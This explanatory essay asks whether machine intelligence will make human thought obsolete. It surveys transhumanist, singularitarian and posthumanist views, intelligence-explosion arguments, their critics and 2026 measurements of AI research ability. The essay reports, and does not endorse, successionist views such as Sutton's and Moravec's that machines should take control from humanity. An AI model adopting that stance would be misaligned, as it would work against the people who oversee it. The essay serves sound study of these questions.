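# Will machine intelligence make human intelligence obsolete? The claim in posthumanism, transhumanism and singularitarian thought, and its critics

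## What is claimed, and who claims it

Transhumanism, singularitarianism and posthumanism are three bodies of thought about how technology will change human beings. Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to go far beyond the present human limits of mind, body and lifespan. Singularitarians expect a singularity, a point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee, and they think people should prepare for it or bring it about. Some writers use "posthumanism" for the expectation of posthumans, beings descended from humans or made by them, with capacities far beyond those of any present human. Others use it for an academic criticism of how Western philosophy has pictured "man". The three share some vocabulary and some members, and outsiders often treat them as one movement that predicts machines will outthink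 people and then take their place.

That prophecy is really four claims.

1. Machines will outperform people at thinking.
2. People will then not be needed for thinking, because something else does it better or more cheaply. This is redundancy.
3. Control of the future will pass from people to machines. This is succession.
4. Succession ought to happen. The name for this view is successionism, and its holders think succession would be good even if humans then died out.

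The first three are forecasts, but the fourth is a value judgement, and knowing everything about how machines will develop would not be enough to settle it.

A person can accept one of the four claims and reject the next. Even if a machine reads X-rays better than any radiologist, a hospital may still need radiologists, because the machine is expensive to run or because a doctor and a machine together catch errors that each would miss alone. Redundancy does not settle who is in control, since a landowner who never touches a plough still decides what the tenants plant. And many of the people who warn most loudly about artificial intelligence think succession is quite likely and dread it.

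Early statements of the idea differ in how far they go. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) quotes the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to surpass every human intellect would also design better machines than people can, and would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". The word "need" implies that human inventors would become redundant. Good did not take the third claim for granted, since he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, went further in 1993. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." That is close to the third claim, but Vinge counted human extinction among the possible results and was not recommending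 it.

Successionism can also be conditional, in which case it needs no forecast. In *How We Became Posthuman*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (1999) recalls a remark by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who in old age called man about the nastiest and most destructive of the animals. McCulloch saw no reason why machines shouldn't take over if people could build ones that had more fun than people do.

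### Transhumanism

In *Transhumanism*, a 1957 essay that a journal reprinted in 2015, the English biologist Julian Huxley offered the word as a name for a new belief. Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, believed that the human species as a whole can transcend itself, "man remaining man", by realising new possibilities of its own nature. He proposed to achieve this through better education, more beautiful towns, a policy to check population growth, and techniques of spiritual development, which he thought people could learn much as they learn dancing or tennis. The essay does not mention thinking machines. Huxley expected humans themselves to reach an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, a fossil human from China.

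The modern movement arose separately from this essay. Max More writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that his 1990 article introduced the term independently and that Huxley's use came to light only years later. More, a British philosopher who moved to California and has acknowledged a debt to Nietzsche, defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies of life that seek to continue and speed up "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form" through science and technology, guided by "life-promoting" values. Under this definition man no longer remains man, and because it refers to intelligent life rather than humanity, a reader could apply it to a world of machines. More's explanation is narrower. He says that people become posthuman by applying technology to themselves, and that progress is possible and desirable but not inevitable.

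The organisations formed at about the same time. According to Bostrom's history, More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute's mailing list brought together people who had until then pursued life extension, space colonies or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) in separate groups. In 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give the movement a form that universities could take seriously, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in it. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It is now called Humanity+.

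Transhumanism's main statement of doctrine is *The Transhumanist FAQ*, usually cited in the version by Bostrom (2003). It defines transhumanism first as a movement which affirms that people can and should fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, above all by making technologies that end ageing and enhance human capacities widely available. The second part of the definition is the study of the potential benefits and dangers of such technologies. Humanity+ still publishes the same two-part definition.

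Bostrom accepts the first claim and, at least for invention, the second. He writes that superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field, may be the last invention people need to make, and that it would do science better than they can. He firmly rejects the fourth claim, saying that transhumanists do not aim to replace existing people with "a new breed of super-beings". In his view, people are not disposable, and it would be wrong to let existing people die unnecessarily so that better ones could take their place. More than fifty people commented on drafts of the FAQ, so this is the movement's stated position and not only Bostrom's. However, the association was seeking respectability, which gave it a motive to state the position firmly.

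The principle protects persons from being discarded. Bostrom also denies that moral status depends on species, and he aims to give everyone, including people not yet born, the option of becoming posthuman. If every human being freely took that option, no humans in the present sense would remain, and nobody would have broken the principle. So a transhumanist can reject replacement without caring whether the human species continues. That indifference does not imply wanting people gone, though it is easy to see why some critics infer that it does.

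### One word for two singularities

In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The term has since acquired other meanings. In the FAQ, Bostrom describes a hypothetical point at which progress becomes so fast that the world changes almost beyond recognition within months, days or even hours. He says the most likely cause would be an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which smarter systems design still smarter ones. Popular accounts tend to omit his caution that a change can be abrupt without being unpredictable, and that anyone who claims nothing can be known about life after the singularity needs a separate argument for it.

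Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, compared the rival accounts and found that every careful one includes acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Eden also found that they differ on whether software or people become superintelligent. In one scenario, software becomes smarter than people, which Eden ranks among the greatest potential threats to human existence. In the other, people amplify their own intelligence by merging their biology with technology, and their descendants no longer suffer disease, ageing or hunger. Eden blames much of the confusion in public debate on journalists and critics who mix up the two scenarios. For instance, a critic who cites killer robots to attack the hope of human transcendence is using an objection to the first scenario against the second.

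The two outcomes have different implications for the four claims. After a machine singularity, the strongest minds are not human and perhaps not derived from any particular human. After an enhancement singularity, they are former humans or the children of humans, and the unaided brain has become obsolete. The second outcome may be much better for people who get the enhancement, but someone who refuses it or cannot afford it would be in a similar position either way, outclassed by minds with different interests.

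Eden's distinction between the scenarios is also less clear in practice. Vinge thought that the same event could come about through artificial intelligence, large computer networks, the integration of people with computers, or some other way of amplifying intelligence. Bostrom describes mind uploading, which fits both scenarios. Engineers would copy a particular person's mind from the brain to a computer, then speed it up and improve it. The result would be a machine superintelligence with that person's memories.

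The meaning of "singularitarian" has also changed. According to the *Singularitarianism* entry on LessWrong, a site where many of these discussions took place, someone writing as Mark Plus coined the word, which at first meant a person who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) defined a singularitarian as someone who believes that the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works for it, rather than someone who only believes it will happen.

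Yudkowsky added a condition he called globalism, which requires a singularitarian to be willing to share the fate of the majority of humanity. This excludes someone who hopes to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind, but includes someone who expects the singularity to exterminate humanity "and go on to better things", provided that they expect to die too. Because the definition covers both successionists and their opponents, the word alone does not show where a person stands on the fourth claim. Yudkowsky himself was working to bring superintelligence about in 2000, and later became one of the best-known people arguing that nobody should build it because it would kill everyone.

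Transpolitica's later *The Singularitarian Stance* uses the label even more loosely, for an integrated set of views about the possible emergence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI without the narrowness of existing systems. Bostrom reported in 2005 that transhumanists disagreed about the prospect of a singularity. Some thought it likely, while others thought it more probable that AI would never bring any very sudden change.

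### Two posthumanisms

*What's Wrong With Posthumanism?*, an essay in the online journal *Rhizomes*, uses hyphens to distinguish two senses of "posthumanism." "Post-humanism" refers to what comes after humanism, a set of ideas. Literature and philosophy departments work with this sense, usually called critical posthumanism. Transhumanists are concerned with "post-human-ism," which refers to what comes after the human itself.

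Scholars generally credit the literary critic Ihab Hassan with coining "posthumanism". In a 1977 talk, discussed in Joseph Tabbi's *Mary Shelley's Modern and Shelley Jackson's Postmodern Prometheus* (2024), Hassan suggested that five hundred years of humanism might be ending, and called the new word a "dubious neologism". The humanism he had in mind is a view of what human beings are, and goes well beyond kindness or secular ethics. Literariness' *Posthumanist Criticism* (2018) takes Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* (1637) as the clear example, in which the human being stands at the centre of things, is absolutely distinct from machines and animals, and shares one essence with all other human beings. The philosopher Rosi Braidotti argued in *The Posthuman* (2013) that the "man" of this humanism was never a neutral description. He was European and male, and philosophers who took him as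 the measure of humanity ranked women, colonised peoples and animals below him.

For Hayles, too, the posthuman means the end of "a certain conception of the human", not the end of humanity. That conception is of an autonomous self who owns his own person and exercises his will by free choice. She writes that it fitted, at best, the fraction of humanity with the wealth, power and leisure to think of themselves that way. In her usage, a person with no implant or altered gene can count as posthuman, because the term depends on how people understand the self.

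In his FAQ, Bostrom rejects the idea that people could become posthuman by changing their self-conception, calling it "a confusion or corruption of the original meaning of the term". He says that becoming posthuman requires radical changes to brains and bodies. His appeal to an original meaning is historically shaky, since Hassan gave his talk eleven years before the first issue of *Extropy*. Still, the complaint has a point, because readers who don't know an author's camp can't tell which sense of "We are already posthuman" the author intends. The claim is an arguable thesis about ideas in Hayles's sense and plainly false in Bostrom's.

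### Where some of them stand

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), accepts all four claims. In his 2023 talk "AI Succession", he argued that control will inevitably pass to machines and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached much the same conclusion decades earlier, in *Mind Children* (1988). Hayles counts him among the researchers who expect intelligent machines to displace humans as the dominant form of life. On this view, people could then accept obsolescence or delay it for a while by becoming machines themselves. As the title suggests, Moravec regarded the machines as humanity's offspring, and he was content for them to take its place.

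Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose books popularized the singularity, is harder to place. He is as confident of the first claim as Moravec, and John Kennedy Philip's *A Philosophical History of Transhumanism* reports that he expects the singularity in about 2045. But Eden puts him on the enhancement side because he expects people to merge with their technology. On that view humans keep control, since the superintelligent beings will be us. This answers the third claim if the merged being is still the same person as before, but only renames it if not.

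Bostrom treats the third claim as a danger to prevent. He wrote in 2003 that anyone who means to build a superintelligence should make friendliness to humans its top goal, and should first have to make a strong case that launching it is safer than the alternatives. Max More denies that any outcome is fated and hopes that people will change themselves. Neither man wants machines to replace humanity, and a large part of the movement shares this view, although outsiders suspect the movement of wanting that replacement.

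Hayles grants that machines displace people in particular jobs, and in 1999 she gave the example of robotic arms in Japanese and American assembly plants. She does not conclude from this that machines will make human intelligence obsolete, because she thinks human awareness depends on a body with a long evolutionary history that no machine shares. In an interview with Jesse Damiani (2025), in *When We Became Posthuman*, she said that human evolution will from now on be inseparable from the evolution of AI. She described the relation as symbiosis and said it brings existential risks as well as opportunities. She also said the belief that human cognition is superior to every other kind has helped cause the present ecological crises.

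That last point explains why most critical posthumanists reject the prophecy. They object to the old ranking of minds, and a forecast that machines will overtake people keeps that ranking and changes only who comes first. This objection has force against the way Moravec and others describe the future, but less against the forecast itself. Machines could still come to do better than people at the work on which income and power depend, whether or not it makes sense to rank minds on a single scale.

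## The argument that machines will outthink people

Most predictions that machines will outthink people go back to the short argument behind Good's remark about the last invention. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called a machine that far surpasses every human intellect "ultraintelligent" and reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
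2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any person can.
3. If people designed the first one, it can design a better machine than they could, and so a better machine than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies to it and to every machine after it.

Good called the result an intelligence explosion and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. Much of his paper is about how to build the first machine. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a phrase that fairly describes the systems companies sell now. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since other machines would design them.

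He also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. His definition compares the machine with any one person, however clever. But large organisations design computers, and a machine that outperforms each engineer separately might not outperform several thousand working together. Copying probably answers this worry, because the owner of one such machine could run thousands of copies, given enough chips and electricity. Step 4 has a more serious gap, because it establishes only that each machine is better than the last, not how much better it is or how long it takes to design.

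### Arguments from computer hardware

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that machines able to simulate the results of actions much faster than people can would break with the human past as sharply as humans broke with the animals. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can imagine what an action would lead to before they try it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. Vinge thought the new break was near largely because computer hardware was steadily improving.

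Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight. If it would not, faster chips alone would not produce strong superhumanity. Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Some researchers at a 1992 workshop suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most estimates allow, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress would then level off because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and runaway growth in intelligence would never start.

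In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the brain. He started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points of an image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

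Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak test, since a hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

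Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the brain is also doubtful. He scaled by volume, but by his own figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion against about 100 million), and scaling by neurons would cut his estimate from 100 million MIPS to one million. Yet even 100 million MIPS allows only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate a real one. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

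Nobody had such programs, but Moravec argued that software tends to arrive when the hardware does. At around 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on features that programmers had built by hand, while above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. On this view, growth in computing power determines when new methods appear. The estimate itself does not support that view, and it does not cover what happens after machines match people.

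Ray Kurzweil proposed the law of accelerating returns to explain the pace. Moravec had charted the computing power that $1,000 would buy since 1900 and found that it had grown faster than exponentially, with the doubling time shrinking from two years after the Second World War to about one year in the late 1990s. Kurzweil saw the same pattern in biological evolution and in technology as a whole. In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", he argued that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next, so the process speeds up. In his account, any single technology starts slowly, grows fast and then levels off, but overall growth continues because another technology eventually takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes.

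Kurzweil also gave the law a simple mathematical form. He assumed that computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to itself. He got even faster growth by also assuming that the resources people devote to computing grow exponentially.

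The argument's weak point is its assumption that a successor technology will always be ready. Moravec describes engineers in the mid-1970s who gave detailed reasons why chips would soon stop improving, when research laboratories already had solutions. His example is a good reason to distrust such warnings, but it does not show that every future warning will be false. Kurzweil's curve also measures the price of calculations, so linking cheap calculation to intelligence requires a separate argument.

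### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, tried to state the case so that an opponent would have to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

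- There will be AI.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Each of Chalmers's premises holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means wars and other disasters, a lack of resources, people's unwillingness to continue, or deliberate prevention. He allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, so his conclusion is much milder than Vinge's. He also proposed to measure intelligence by behaviour alone. The philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could behave just as a person does and still understand nothing. Chalmers replied that this doesn't matter for his argument, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

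Chalmers offered two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Someone could object that evolution needed enormous luck, or that the brain isn't a mechanical system. Chalmers thought neither objection was likely to be right, though he did not regard the matter as settled.

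The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers asked whether the method would be "extendible", meaning easy to improve in ways that produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible either, because a more faithful copy is no smarter than the original. Machine learning is different, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

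The third premise is Good's argument, which depends on an assumption Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the forty-ninth successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. Chalmers also considered diminishing returns, where a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. There is no explosion in this case, even though every machine designs a better one, as the steps in Good's argument require.

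Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is that fairly small differences in ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. In his example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. The comparison is suggestive, but it concerns one exceptional man who worked with other mathematicians and engineers, and it covers a single step. The thesis has to hold for many steps, over a range of intelligence that nobody has observed.

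### How fast the feedback runs

A simple equation sorts the possibilities:

dI/dt = cI^r

Here I is intelligence and dI/dt is its growth rate. The constant c covers whatever does not depend on intelligence, such as a fixed supply of chips. The exponent r measures how strongly intelligence feeds its own growth. The equation implies that each doubling of I takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes one year.

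| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.8 years | about 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 0.7 years | 0.5 years | 0.35 years | about 3.3 years |

If r is below 1, machines keep improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and at 1.5 the equation gives infinitely many doublings in about 3.4 years. Energy and the laws of physics limit any real process, so r must eventually fall. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires only that r stay above 1 until machines are far beyond people.

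Kurzweil's two assumptions amount to r = 1, as does Chalmers's proportionality thesis if every generation of machines takes equally long to design the next. Growth becomes faster than exponential when the machines also think faster. Chalmers described a case in which each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. To an outside observer, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into four years. In his case of diminishing returns, intelligence has a ceiling, whereas even a low fixed r would let it grow without limit.

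The equation doesn't specify what I measures, and r depends on that choice. The same machines can show exponential growth on one scale and linear growth on the logarithm of that scale. Chalmers saw this difficulty and asked for a measure that agrees reasonably well with ordinary judgements of intelligence. That is sensible, but nobody has such a measure for machines far beyond human level, so a curve alone can't settle the argument.

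### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Chalmers was mildly disappointed, in his 2012 reply to the commentaries on his article, that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford, later did so in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He argued that the hypothesis needs scientifically implausible growth assumptions, and that Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences do not overcome the case for doubt.

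One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The easy improvements come first, and there is no reason to expect this to change when machines do the research. Thorstad also points to fields such as chess, where exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in performance.

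These facts damage the argument less than they first appear to. While the number of chip researchers rose eighteenfold, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold. If better chips had done the research themselves, in proportion to their power, the feedback would easily have outrun the growing difficulty. Chips did not do the research, and a million times as many transistors is not equivalent to a million times as many researchers. But the eighteenfold figure alone does not show that r is below 1, because r also depends on how much research a given improvement in AI makes possible. The chess example runs into the problem with scales, because chess ratings are already logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

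Thorstad's other main worry is bottlenecks, and arithmetic supports it. Suppose that experiments take up a quarter of all research time and that machines reduce the time for everything else to zero. Research then goes only four times as fast, however intelligent the machines become. AI research depends on experiments that run for days or weeks on scarce chips, and thinking faster does not shorten them. An able researcher can get by with fewer experiments, though, by choosing the ones that teach the most. In 2026 people began to measure how far this can reduce the number of experiments needed.

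### Whether intelligence belongs to a single mind

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued against the idea of runaway machine intelligence in a 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence is situational, meaning that a brain solves problems as part of a body, an environment and a culture, and that improving the brain alone cannot make it much more effective. He pointed out that children who grow up without human company do not become intelligent adults, and that people with extraordinary IQs rarely have extraordinary effects on the world. Most of what humans can do, he added, depends on language, books, tools and institutions that no individual invented.

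The objection works well against the idea that a lone computer could become omnipotent just by thinking. It also weakens Chalmers's example, since Turing's achievements depended on his surroundings as well as his brain. But surroundings alone are not enough. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in their homes, almost as if they were children, and the chimpanzees did not learn to talk. AI systems can also draw on human culture from the start. They learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, search the internet, and increasingly work in teams, using the same software and equipment as human researchers.

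Another of Chollet's arguments, about science as a whole, is harder to answer. Science already improves itself, since discoveries provide better instruments and theories for making further discoveries. Yet he thought that its progress was roughly linear, even though the number of scientists and their funding had grown exponentially. He may be right about the past, although "linear" again depends on the scale. Believers in an explosion can reply that science gained more scientists and improved their tools and training, but human brains stayed the same throughout. If machines take over the research, the researchers themselves can improve too. Whether this would change the outcome is still disputed.

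Other critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity, as the equation assumes. Someone can be brilliant at mathematics and a poor judge of people, and the correlations between abilities that psychologists find in humans may not hold in machines. Chalmers restated his argument to avoid the assumption. He wrote that it needs only one ability that helps to create more of itself, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Programming is a candidate, because if people can build machines that program better than they do, and those machines can build even better programmers, programming ability could explode even if no one has defined intelligence.

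The argument works when restated in terms of programming ability, but its conclusion is narrower. An explosion in programming ability would improve other abilities only as far as they are connected with it. Chalmers thought this connection was more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and he suspected that the ability to calculate would track a measure of intelligence better than wisdom would. Someone could therefore accept a programming explosion and still doubt that machines will outthink people at everything. The feedback itself depends only on the abilities used to make better AI.

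### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

One of those abilities is deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning existing models. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours of computing, and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard.

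Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for one with a human expert. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. This matters to the bottleneck objection because doubling what a researcher gets from each hour of computing has much the same effect as doubling the supply of chips.

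Jaffe and Sherburn found slower growth in the same experiments when they ignored computing time and compared only the final results. By this measure, the models' scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ this much because progress on a problem usually slows as work continues. If an expert's last twenty hours add only a few per cent to the score, a model that is a few per cent better can match the expert's final result in half the time. That saving is valuable, but it does not make the model twice as good at solving hard problems.

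Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having another model classify 540 of the solutions that the AI systems submitted. None contained a component missing from the existing literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' solutions contained no new components either, so this result doesn't distinguish the AI systems from people. AI has meanwhile proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. But the recent gains on the problems in the study came from tuning, combining and adapting known methods, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if the next gains require new methods.

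The eight problems were also unusual in giving the models a quick and reliable score of their progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the lower figure unfairly compares the model with experts who had the score. The drop still suggests that much of the performance depended on clear feedback, which researchers at the frontier often lack.

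Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models their problems, but a researcher also has to choose which problems deserve the effort. Zhong, Xu and colleagues studied that choice in *IdeaTaste* (November 2026). They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers about 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The agents often found the problems that people went on to study, but seldom the concrete approaches.

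A proposal that matches no human paper could still be the best of all, so Zhong and colleagues had experts rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the unmatched proposals lowest. However, several of the six models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results probably understate what the strongest systems can do.

Stronger models also have trouble here, though the gap is smaller. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

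Agents also make poor judgements when they have to carry out a whole project. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. They read the literature, set up their own computing and ran hundreds of experiments unaided. The original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had kept pursuing unpromising directions, even when automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. Two papers are a very small sample, and the model was older than the one that beat the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test.

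In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the main figures from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its flagship model. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's working code, but about 88% of changes still needed human correction. People were still essential to choose directions, design experiments and diagnose training failures. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

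That explanation points to a general difficulty in inferring feedback from a graph of progress. The growth equation treats c as constant, but AI companies spend more on chips and staff every year, and this can speed up progress even if r is well below 1.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more excited account about six weeks later. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that, in an interview with the *Financial Times*, he credited advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to develop its successors, with faster development and better performance. He added that human oversight would remain essential. His statement doesn't strictly contradict the October report, since Google had released several more models in recent months, and AI can help with much of the work without measurably speeding up development overall. But the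 October report gave figures, while Mint's account gives none for the speed-up, and Kavukcuoglu was promoting his company's products. The October evidence deserves more weight until DeepMind publishes something comparable for the later models.

Jaffe and Sherburn tried to work out what their results would imply for the feedback, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In one of the model's scenarios, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last through better judgement alone, which corresponds to r above 1. This happened in 51% of simulations with the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, and in 88% when Jaffe and Sherburn put in their faster trend. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues, that it carries over from single-chip problems to frontier research, and that the ability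 to choose problems improves equally fast.

Jaffe and Sherburn made a similar calculation with an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who ask when AI could keep algorithmic progress going on its own. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at 0.154, meaning that each additional point on an index of general AI ability has to raise effective research effort by about 15%. From the speed-ups that researchers report, they estimated the actual figure at about 0.09, below the threshold. When Jaffe and Sherburn added the benefit of choosing experiments better, progress became self-sustaining across most of the plausible range. This result assumes that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable half of the assumptions, and it fails to do so at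 all once experiments take up more than about 30% of the budget.

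## What it would mean for human intelligence to be obsolete

Even if the feedback does occur and machines come to do every kind of thinking better than people, whether human thought would be obsolete depends on what people want it for. Electric light made candles obsolete for lighting a house, but people still put them on dinner tables. The pocket calculator replaced the slide rule more completely, because hardly anyone had wanted a slide rule for anything but its answers.

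A method is obsolete for a purpose when something else serves that purpose at least as well and at no greater cost. A machine that outperforms people may therefore not make them obsolete, because it may cost too much or because the purpose may include a person. For example, a machine that judges guilt more accurately than a jury does not give a defendant the jury of fellow citizens he or she wants.

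People often want thinking for its product, such as a diagnosis or a bridge design, and someone who wants only the product has no reason to care what did the thinking. But people also value thinking as an activity. They do crosswords because they enjoy solving them, not because they need the answers, so a machine that fills in the grid defeats the purpose. Understanding is harder to classify because it results from thinking but exists only in the mind that has it. A machine can give a patient a correct diagnosis and a clear explanation, but the patient still has to understand them.

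### Work for people who are worse at everything

The forecast of redundancy looks safest for products, which are what most employers pay for. Even there, it does not follow just from the machines being better. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade when one of them produces everything more efficiently. His argument, which economists call comparative advantage, works just as well for a person and a machine. Imagine a clinic with one machine and one doctor, whose work is equally good but who differ in what they get done in an hour:

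| | Test results analysed | Patients advised |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 |
| Doctor | 2 | 5 |

The clinic has to advise 40 patients a day, and the machine and the doctor each work eight hours. If the machine works alone, it spends four hours advising the patients and analyses 400 results in the other four. If the doctor advises the patients, which takes her whole day, the machine can analyse 800. Hiring her therefore yields 400 extra results a day, although she could have analysed only 16 herself. If each result is worth a dollar, the clinic gains by employing her at any wage below $400 a day. She is worse at both tasks, but in the time each takes to advise a patient, the machine could analyse ten results and she could analyse less than half of one.

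The argument is sound for a clinic that cannot get a second machine. But software is cheap to copy, so suppose the clinic can rent as many machine-hours as it likes. The doctor's day of work saves four machine-hours, so the clinic will pay her no more than those hours would cost. If a machine-hour rents for $100, she can earn up to $400 a day. At $10 an hour she can earn up to $40, and at $1, up to $4. In general, a person's maximum hourly wage is the machine's hourly rent multiplied by the person's output as a fraction of the machine's, in the task where that fraction is largest.

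The doctor keeps her comparative advantage at every rent, but Ricardo's argument does not guarantee her a wage she can live on. It also leaves out the cost of working together. If correcting her mistakes costs the clinic $5 a day, the clinic would not employ her at the lowest rent even if she worked for free.

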